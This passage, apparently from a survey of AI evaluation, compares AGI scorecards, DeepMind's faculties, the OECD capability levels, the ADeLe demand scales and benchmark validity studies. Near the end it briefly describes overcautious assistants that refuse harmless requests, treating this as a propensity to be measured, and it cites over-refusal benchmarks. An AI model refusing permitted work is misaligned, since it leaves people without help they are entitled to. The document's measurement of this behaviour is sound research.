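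Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, and a model that has memorised one dataset can still fail on rephrased questions. But graders may disagree, so a difference of a few points between two people's estimates would mean little.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
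|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from tasks with images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. The total therefore rose partly because OpenAI added new kinds of input and output, and partly because the model got better at reasoning and mathematics.

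The largest gap is in storing new memories. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and applying a format the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points. Both could quickly retrieve ideas from their training, but they lost all four points for accuracy because they often made up facts.

Developers can partly make up for such gaps. A model with a large context window, the amount of text it can process at once, can reread a whole project every time instead of remembering it. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. Rereading takes a lot of computing power, and it fails when a task builds on weeks of experience. These limits are a good reason to test memory separately, although a customer may not care how a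 system gets the work done.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with taking its list of abilities from a theory that AI developers cannot revise to suit themselves. But it points out that how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine the scores is still open to choice. These choices can differ widely. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but it has only five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A language model without a body that was perfect in the other four domains would score 50%, whereas the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct anything for the missing body.

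The 100% mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical university graduate. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, which is now far behind the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Three means, three assumptions

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, which would severely limit its usefulness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means that penalise uneven profiles:

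M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for the domain scores, and the exponent p controls how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean.

Suppose a system scores 0.8 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth:

Arithmetic: (9 × 0.8 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.73

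Geometric: (0.8⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) = 0.65

Harmonic: 10 / (9/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 0.47

The means also respond differently when the system changes.

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Nine at 0.8, one at 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Nine at 0.8, one at 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one domain cancels a loss of 0.1 in any other, however weak or strong the two domains are. This suits a user whose tasks each need just one ability. If each score is the chance of success in that domain and the user picks a domain at random, the system succeeds 73% of the time.

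With the geometric mean, if the weak score halves from 0.1 to 0.05, keeping the mean the same would take a doubling of another score or an 8% rise in all nine others, from 0.8 to about 0.86. This is the right assumption for a job with ten steps that each need a different ability. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or 1.3%, the same as for a system with a 65% chance at every step.

The harmonic mean allows the least substitution. If the weak score halves, the mean can't return to its original 0.47, since even perfect scores in the other nine domains would raise it to at most 0.34. The scores can be treated as speeds. If the system, at its original scores, works through ten jobs of equal size one after another, one in each domain, the job in the weak domain takes nearly half the total time, and the average speed is 0.47.

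None of the three means is correct for general intelligence, since real work includes all these cases. A total can still be useful if the user knows which kind of work it represents.

Fourati avoids choosing a single value of p by averaging M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, apparently an earlier version of its score, to 24%. The geometric and harmonic means are zero if any domain is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This number is arbitrary but has a large effect. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% rather than 16%, and its overall score about 36% rather than 24%, even though the difference between 0% and 1% on a test of memory is hardly measurable.

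Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because benchmark percentages depend on how hard the designers made the test. Easier puzzles would have appeared to support a higher score.

Strict means also depend more on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got six of ten points for hearing because it recognised speech well and spoke fairly well, but it got nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. When Fourati took a geometric mean of these scores, its hearing score dropped from 60% to nearly zero. Any broad ability includes something a system can't do at all, so a strict enough mean over a fine enough list would give zero to almost every system, and probably to most people.

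### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework, which has no total score. The lead author, Ryan Burnell, had earlier looked for common factors in language models' scores. Shane Legg, whose universal measure doesn't refer to humans, is a co-author.

They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as mental tests, and it differs considerably from the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues.

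| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Separate domain | Part of memory |
| Reading | Domain shared with writing | Part of perception |
| Planning | 1 point within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Understanding other people | Mainly 2 points within reasoning | Separate faculty |
| Speed | Separate domain | Measured, but not a faculty |
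| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation |

Both teams started from research on humans but produced different lists, so that research is evidently not enough to settle what belongs on the list. A model that knows a great deal but misjudges people would score higher on the first scorecard than on the second.

### Comparing a system with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage evaluation. Examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and across a wide range of difficulty. The tasks should be secret, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The examiners then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school and are otherwise representative of the population. Finally, they calculate the share of these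 adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

A system whose profile falls below the human median in some faculty will probably struggle with some real work, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches nearly everyone in the sample at everything tested. Beating the median in all ten is an intermediate standard that few people meet. If the faculties correlate at 0.5, as human mental tests roughly do, and scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 11 meets it.

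A sample of 200 adults has only two people in its top 1%, so a claim about the 99th percentile would rest on very little data. A system that outperforms everyone can't reach a higher percentile, however much it improves. Like IQ scores, percentiles depend on the population used for comparison, though this population is well defined and changes slowly.

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. The researchers leave tool access to be decided test by test, and require only that people taking the test get the same tools.

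The paper profiles imaginary systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. To get more tests, DeepMind held a contest with Kaggle, a data science competition website. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) invited test designs for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totaled $200,000, and entries closed in April 2026. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by one of the winners in executive functions, whose team also entered a test of metacognition.

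Entrants could try their tests on a range of leading models. Before a test can become part of a profile, someone still has to give it to a large representative sample of adults, which costs much more than running it on a few models. A shortage of such human results had already hampered the attempt to add human groups to Epoch AI's index.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD wanted indicators that a minister of education could use without interpreting benchmark scores, and it published a trial version in June 2025 after five years of work. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as looking up information with a search engine. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Moving up a level means handling a different kind of problem, such as working in a cluttered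 room instead of a tidy one, rather than scoring higher on one test.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts, including Hernández-Orallo, developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts used good tests where they existed, along with competitions and studies of single systems. For abilities such as creativity and social interaction, they had few formal tests and relied largely on their own judgement. They also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

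The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Ability | Level | What the experts thought AI still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good social perception combined with a body and an identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliability on problems described in ordinary language |
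| Creativity | 3 | Not stated |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Judging its own knowledge, integrating unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handling varied objects in changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with many steps, reliable work with people |

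All the ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes to how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to land near the middle. A 3 in language and a 3 in vision therefore don't mean that AI is equally close to humans in both. The levels are ordinal, so averaging them would make no sense.

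Like the EFF's catalogue, the table records what the field as a whole could do, not what any one system could do. Creativity was rated 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while typical language models were at level 2.

The rules for assigning levels are not quite consistent. According to the chapter on method, AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, but the overview requires only most of them. The experts gave language models a 3 for language despite their failures in reasoning and their inability to keep learning. Under the stricter rule, the rating would probably have been 2. The scales are also inconsistent about the level at which AI stops inventing facts. One places this at level 5, while another places critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related skill, at level 3.

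Some of the ratings are out of date. The experts doubted that language models could reason analytically, but two years later AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD acknowledged the scales needed updating and promised a revision for early 2026. In June 2026, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but apparently no revised ratings.

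The exposure measure compares AI's levels on the nine scales with what each occupation requires. By this measure, the gaps are smallest in administrative work and routine information processing, and largest in jobs that need judgement, understanding of people and responsibility. If the measure still uses the November 2024 ratings, it probably understates how close AI has come to meeting the requirements of occupations that depend on reasoning.

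### Do human categories fit machines?

The CHC abilities are patterns in how people differ from one another. Machines differ in other ways and for other reasons, so the same categories may not be a sensible way to divide their abilities. This objection is related to the case against giving machines IQ tests, but it concerns the list of abilities as well as the scale.

Memory, for example, works differently in humans and language models. Human brains hold a telephone number for a few seconds differently from how they store last summer's holiday, so Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory and long-term storage separately. A language model has its context window, its trained parameters and sometimes a folder of notes. A note may last for years, but the model has to read it back into the context window before using it. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask only how well a system keeps track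 of information over time, without assuming any human mechanism.

Some statistical evidence also supports the objection, though it comes mostly from one benchmark. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis of language models, knowledge and reading formed a single ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains.

A list of abilities drawn from differences between people can also leave out those that all healthy adults have, just as factor analysis misses those that all models share. Machines also have abilities with no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving distances by laser and producing images directly, and expect more to appear.

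The defence of these scorecards is that people mostly want to know how AI compares with them. A worker wants to know which parts of a job a machine could take over, and a school has to decide what pupils should still learn. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, so a scale based on them stays stable while benchmarks saturate. For these purposes, a category such as "social interaction" is useful if jobs require it and tests can show how well a machine performs it, whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the machine.

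This defence justifies comparing machines with people and makes the scorecards worth having. It does not justify assuming, as users tend to, that a system with a high score for reasoning will reason well on untested tasks. Decades of research support such predictions for people, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to machines' performance in practice. Researchers can settle the question by using the profile to predict results on new tasks and counting how often the predictions are right, which is how the ADeLe team tests its own list of abilities.

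## ADeLe: matching task demands to model abilities

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) describes questions and AI models on the same 18 ability scales. A question's demand level on each scale is how much of that ability a correct answer requires, and a model's score is how much of that ability it has. Comparing the two should explain why a model fails a question and predict how it will do on new ones.

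Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Hernández-Orallo is one of the lead researchers, and ADeLe puts into practice the ability-oriented evaluation advocated in universal psychometrics.

### Rating what a question demands

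Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (how long a competent person would need for it), can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, a question with ten simple additions gives more chances for error than a question with one, but it takes no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth number, unguessability, depends on the answer format. It is 75% for a question with four options, because a blind guess is wrong three times out of four.

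Every scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three sample tasks for each level. Level 5 also includes anything harder. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes from some of the rubrics. For spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a ball thrown in a mild wind will land is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow the school system, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

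Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. A third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86.

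Large errors are rare. In one, the human raters thought a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o put it at level 4, which means university study.

Zhou and colleagues also meant the levels to reflect how many people can answer a question. A question is at level *l* if a group of 10ˡ people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. At level 3 the group has 1,000 people, so it is enough if 0.3% of people know the answer. The knowledge rubrics follow this definition only loosely, since they put high-school material at level 3 and far more than 0.3% of people remember some of it.

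### From answers to an ability profile

A model that fails a hard physics question may lack the knowledge or the reasoning, and hardly any questions require just one ability. ADeLe therefore filters the questions for each ability. To measure knowledge of natural sciences at level 3, for example, it uses only questions at level 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. Across all levels, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for natural sciences.

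ADeLe then plots the model's success rate at each level and fits a logistic curve. As in item response theory, the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 in natural sciences. A model's 18 scores form its ability profile.

The filter compares levels across different scales, so it counts level 4 in attention as a greater demand than level 3 in reasoning, although nobody has shown that the steps on the two scales are equally large.

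An invented model with two abilities, knowledge and reasoning, shows how the method works. A question that demands level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning counts towards the knowledge curve only. A question at level 3 on both counts towards both curves. Suppose the filtered results are as follows:

| Demand level | Knowledge questions solved | Reasoning questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 82% |
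| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 73% | 38% |
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 5 | 27% | 8% |

The knowledge curve crosses 50% at level 4 and the reasoning curve halfway between levels 2 and 3, so the model's profile is 4 for knowledge and 2.5 for reasoning.

Now someone wants to use the model for a new chemistry problem, which the rubrics rate at level 2 for knowledge and level 4 for reasoning. The model has more than enough knowledge of chemistry, but its reasoning ability is 1.5 levels too low. Reasoning is the higher demand, so the chance of success comes from the reasoning curve and is about 18%. Giving the model a textbook would hardly help, but splitting the problem into steps that need only level-2 reasoning would raise the chance to about 62% for each step. No one could have told from an average benchmark score which kind of help to give.

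### What benchmarks really test

The ratings describe a benchmark before any model has taken it. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that require different levels of it, to separate weak models from strong ones. The questions should also require little of other abilities, because otherwise a model could fail for lack of those instead.

Few of the benchmarks meet both conditions. The ADeLe Team listed the abilities that 14 benchmarks measure according to their designers, and compared them with the abilities that they measure according to the ratings. The validity score appears to be the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on at least one. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. OmniMath scored 33%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. Questions from the Chinese civil service examination, for instance, are supposed to test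 logical reasoning but also require a good deal of knowledge. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

The scoring behind these percentages is harsh. A mathematics test loses points if its problems also require close attention, as hard mathematics problems nearly always do. Any realistic test of professional work would score badly for the same reason. The audit shows that many benchmarks have misleading names, but they may still be useful for other purposes.

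ADeLe is most helpful where studies seem to contradict each other, such as those on whether language models can reason. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, answered nearly every GSM8K question correctly. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite the GSM8K result to argue that the model reasons, or the result on the hard olympiad problems to argue that it doesn't. ADeLe's ratings show that the easy half mostly demands level 3 in reasoning and the hard half mostly level 4, so the model's reasoning ability probably lies between the two.

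Harder versions of a test do not always demand more reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one part with numerical answers and one that requires proofs. Its designers attributed the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the two parts required similar levels of reasoning, but that the proofs required much more skill in written expression. The two parts were also graded differently, so the lower scores have several possible causes.

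### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, solved 10% of the questions and the strongest, o1, solved 84%.

Knowledge scores mostly rose with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people know and want. The last result is surprising but rests on only about 300 questions. In both the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model was hardly better than the second largest on most scales, so size alone brought diminishing returns.

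All 15 models are old by now. The strongest of them, o1, has an ECI of 142.7, and the current record is 174.

### Predicting success on single questions

If the 18 scales describe something real, they should predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The forest estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 19 numbers.

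They scored these predictions by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick at random one question that the model solved and one that it failed, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the solved question the higher chance of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. Suppose a predictor gave 90%, 70% and 40% to three questions the model solved, and 60% and 20% to two that it failed. Of the six pairs of a solved and a failed question, only the pair with 40% and 60% is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

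The researchers ran three versions of the test. In the easiest, the predictor had seen other questions of the same kind. In the other two, they withheld whole types of task or whole benchmarks from its training data.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
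| Demand ratings, o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Demand ratings, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question texts, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The averages give more weight to stronger models. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. On familiar tasks, it did as well as the random forest, but it needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest needed 4 seconds once the ratings existed. On unfamiliar tasks, the random forest using the ratings did better. Its predicted probabilities were also realistic, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

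On Microsoft Research's website, the ADeLe Team reports a higher figure, "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that turn out right. GPT-4o solved 71% of the questions, so someone who predicted success every time would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5. For a user with a truly new kind of work, the fairest single figure is 0.75, the average AUROC for new benchmarks.

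Zhou and colleagues suspect that predictions get worse on new benchmarks because the 20 benchmarks miss many combinations of demands. If so, more varied questions would fix the problem. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it. Predictions worsened most for reasoning models such as o1, and today's leading models are reasoning models.

### How much the 18 scales add

A much simpler method also does fairly well. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. This rating alone gave an average AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on both kinds of unfamiliar task. The full set of ratings therefore adds 0.11 on familiar tasks, but only about 0.05 on new benchmarks.

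Some of the predictive power also has little to do with abilities. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other 16 scales alone reached 0.83 and 0.73, so most of the predictive information does come from the abilities.

Six of the 19 numbers worked almost as well as the whole set on new benchmarks, at 0.74. The researchers advise against dropping the rest, because the most useful scales differed between model families and other benchmarks might depend on abilities that these 20 rarely test. That is a good reason to keep the scales, but the data do not yet show that all 18 are necessary.

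The random forest learns directly from a model's past successes and failures, without using its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that uses only the profile and the demands. For each ability, it applies the logistic curve to the difference between ability and demand, then combines the results in a mean that penalises low values. In the chemistry example, it would combine 88% for knowledge and 18% for reasoning into 43%, ignoring guessing. Its average AUROC was 0.76, and its probabilities were off by 11 percentage points, compared with one point for the random forest. The profiles therefore give a reasonable ranking of how difficult questions will be for a model, but poor estimates of its exact chances of success.

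The ADeLe Team argues that the initial list of abilities matters little if researchers then test how well it predicts results. The evidence is mixed. Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning goals that teachers use, reached only 0.66 on familiar tasks, so a poorly suited list clearly does worse. Nobody has yet run the same test on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues or DeepMind's ten faculties, so we don't know whether ADeLe's list is better than its closest rivals.

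### Do fixed scales stay fixed?

The ADeLe Team's main objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and to factor analysis, is that both are population-based, so a model's results can change when other models or benchmarks are added to the data. ADeLe uses only the model's own answers and ratings that don't depend on which other models were tested, so adding new models would leave existing profiles unchanged.

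Making a test harder doesn't automatically lower a model's ability score. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the filtered questions on natural sciences. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 many times in the test would bring its average below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

METR's time horizon shares this advantage, since it doesn't depend on other models either. But METR's estimates changed when it changed its tasks, and ADeLe's could change for a similar reason. Suppose new benchmarks doubled the number of level-4 knowledge questions in the invented example, and all the new ones also demanded level-4 reasoning. The model would solve at most about 18% of them, compared with 50% of the old ones. Its success rate at that level would fall to at most about 34%, and its knowledge score would drop below 4, although it knew as much as before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their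 filter depends on how demands are correlated in the set of questions, and they recommend adding questions that require only a few abilities.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* raises the same problem for models with uneven abilities. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no physics will fail a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics. ADeLe counts this failure against the model's mathematics score but not its physics score.

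Changing the rater could also cause drift, because a language model has to interpret the rubric even if its text stays the same. If another model rated every question one level higher than GPT-4o did, the predictions would be just as good, because the order of the questions would not change, but all the ability scores would rise by about one level. A high AUROC therefore can't show that two raters use the same scale.

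Direct comparisons between raters are more informative and mostly reassuring. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, almost as well as GPT-4o's, and predicted success about equally well. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92. GPT-4o rated questions that it later answered itself, but this probably doesn't explain its high AUROC, because it remained the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating. Future versions will need the same checks whenever the rater changes.

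### Beyond level 5 and beyond text

The set of questions can saturate even though the scale has no upper limit. The top category, level 5, was meant for the hardest questions of early 2025, and the battery has few of them. For example, only 19 questions reach that level in attention and 23 in picking out relevant information. The best models already solved many of the level 5 questions, so the level at which they would succeed half the time lies above 5, where there are no questions. Zhou and colleagues draw the curve there by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. Scores above 5 depend partly on that assumption, and they become less reliable as models improve.

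Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales without changing the existing levels. A second rubric would apply only to questions now rated 5 or above and spread them over levels 5 to 10. They also suggest adding questions from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Older models' scores would change little, because those models would fail almost all the new questions.

The kind of task ADeLe uses is a harder limit to overcome. All the questions are text, and models answer without tools. None requires a model to work for hours on a computer, notice that a plan has failed and try another, as METR's longest tasks do. The volume scale resembles METR's measure, since most levels represent a tenfold increase in the time a person would need, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. But ADeLe relies on a language model's estimate of that time, while METR times people where it can. The ADeLe Team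 wants to add scales for agents, images and robots, and has invited other researchers to help write them.

Other researchers have begun to use ADeLe's data. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand ratings to predict, before a model answers, how likely it is to be wrong. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab plotted the ADeLe researchers' scores for 21 models against release dates. The best scores rose in nearly straight lines on almost all scales, with no sign of a plateau. On the volume scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which METR also found.

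The Policy Lab also used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, to place pupils on the scales. In the seven ability groups it could compare, models overtook good 13- to 14-year-olds between mid-2023 and mid-2024. This is a more concrete milestone than a score of 4.3. The recent part of the trend is less certain, because the analysis includes no Claude models and its highest scores are above level 5. The analysis also relies on the ADeLe researchers' scores, so it does not test whether another team would get the same profiles.

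## The case for a discipline of AI evaluation modelled on psychometrics

ADeLe puts into practice a broader proposal for evaluating AI. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that evaluators should use psychometrics to measure the abilities behind an AI's performance, instead of testing it mainly on specific tasks. Hernández-Orallo is a co-author, and a version of the paper appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

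The argument starts with how people use general-purpose systems. A chess program does one task, so a buyer can judge it almost entirely by its results at chess. Nobody can list a chatbot's tasks in advance, because users invent new ones, such as writing a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Adding more tests doesn't solve this. The BIG-bench collection has over 200 tasks, including some in biology and medicine, but a doctor using an AI assistant will soon ask for something that isn't among them.

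Evaluators therefore need to measure abilities that carry over to untested tasks. They should test a self-driving car on how it drives, as examiners do with people. But if a system has to find its way around a new place, recognise rotated shapes and draw up plans for an engine, they would learn more by measuring its spatial reasoning.

Wang and colleagues divide evaluation into three stages, which they illustrate with a general medical assistant. Evaluators first decide which abilities matter, such as communication and clinical reasoning, by consulting experts or by factor analysis. They then write questions that require communication but not, for example, spatial reasoning, and score the answers with item response theory. Finally, they check whether repeated tests give similar results and whether higher-scoring systems have more satisfied users.

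Item response theory can compare systems that answered different questions, so evaluators could keep replacing questions that may have leaked. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, applies the same approach to medical AI.

Wang and colleagues overstate how well measures of ability can predict an AI system's performance. They claim that a system that excels at the right abilities should predictably do well as a medical assistant, "even in medical practices yet to be developed". Psychologists have decades of evidence for such predictions about people. The best evidence for AI comes from ADeLe, whose predictions were useful but got worse on new benchmarks, so a hospital would still have to test the system on its own work.

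### Borrowing the methods, not the tests

Wang and colleagues warn against applying psychometrics to AI by giving it tests written for people, although many researchers have done this with personality questionnaires. Reversing the order of the questions can substantially alter a language model's answers, whereas people answer much the same because their answers reflect a stable trait. The questionnaire may therefore not measure any trait of the model.

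An ability can also have different signs in people and in AI models. People who think quickly tend to do well on other mental tests, so psychologists treat speed as a sign of intelligence. Smaller language models are usually faster, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. The scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues gives speed a tenth of its points, which is reasonable for comparing models with people, but a model's speed is weak evidence of its other abilities.

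Even the list of things to measure has to change for AI. Language models often make up facts, which psychologists call confabulation. In people, this occurs mainly with neurological conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, so a test for AI needs to cover it even though a test for healthy adults doesn't. Conversely, emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, which Wang and colleagues would leave out for AI. They would measure only how well a system recognises, understands and responds to the emotions of others.

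*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends that researchers "adapt the measurement logic of psychology, not merely repurpose its questionnaires". This logic includes ways to check whether a question works the same way in two groups. Suppose a group of people and a group of models have the same overall reasoning score, but 80% of the people and only 30% of the models solve a puzzle about a folded sheet of paper. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The puzzle probably requires something besides reasoning that the models lack, so including it would bias the comparison.

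A non-anthropomorphic science can still use human categories such as reasoning or memory, but only as hypotheses that may prove wrong for machines. Researchers who study animals already work this way, because animals can't answer questionnaires. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that cognitive scientists have spent over a century developing tests for animals and humans, and that AI researchers have adopted only a fraction of their methods.

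Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, would also borrow selectively from psychometrics. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends keeping standardised tests but not tests of acquired knowledge, because general AI should be able to learn new skills.

The methods can extend beyond abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes measuring propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. More ability is never a disadvantage, but too much or too little of a propensity can make performance worse. For example, an overly cautious assistant refuses harmless requests, while an assistant that isn't cautious enough helps with dangerous ones.

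### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, but only 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons for dozens of benchmarks at once.

Researchers have adapted two checks from psychology. Tests of the same ability should rank test-takers in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If two reasoning tests correlate at 0.7 both with each other and with a history quiz, those correlations don't show that the tests measure reasoning in particular.

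Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models and four where the answer format distorted the scores.

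The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as much as benchmarks for the same concept. To check this on individual questions, the researchers predicted held-out answers using either one ability shared by a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They compared the two sets of predictions by AUROC, as in the tests of ADeLe.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
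|---|---|
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

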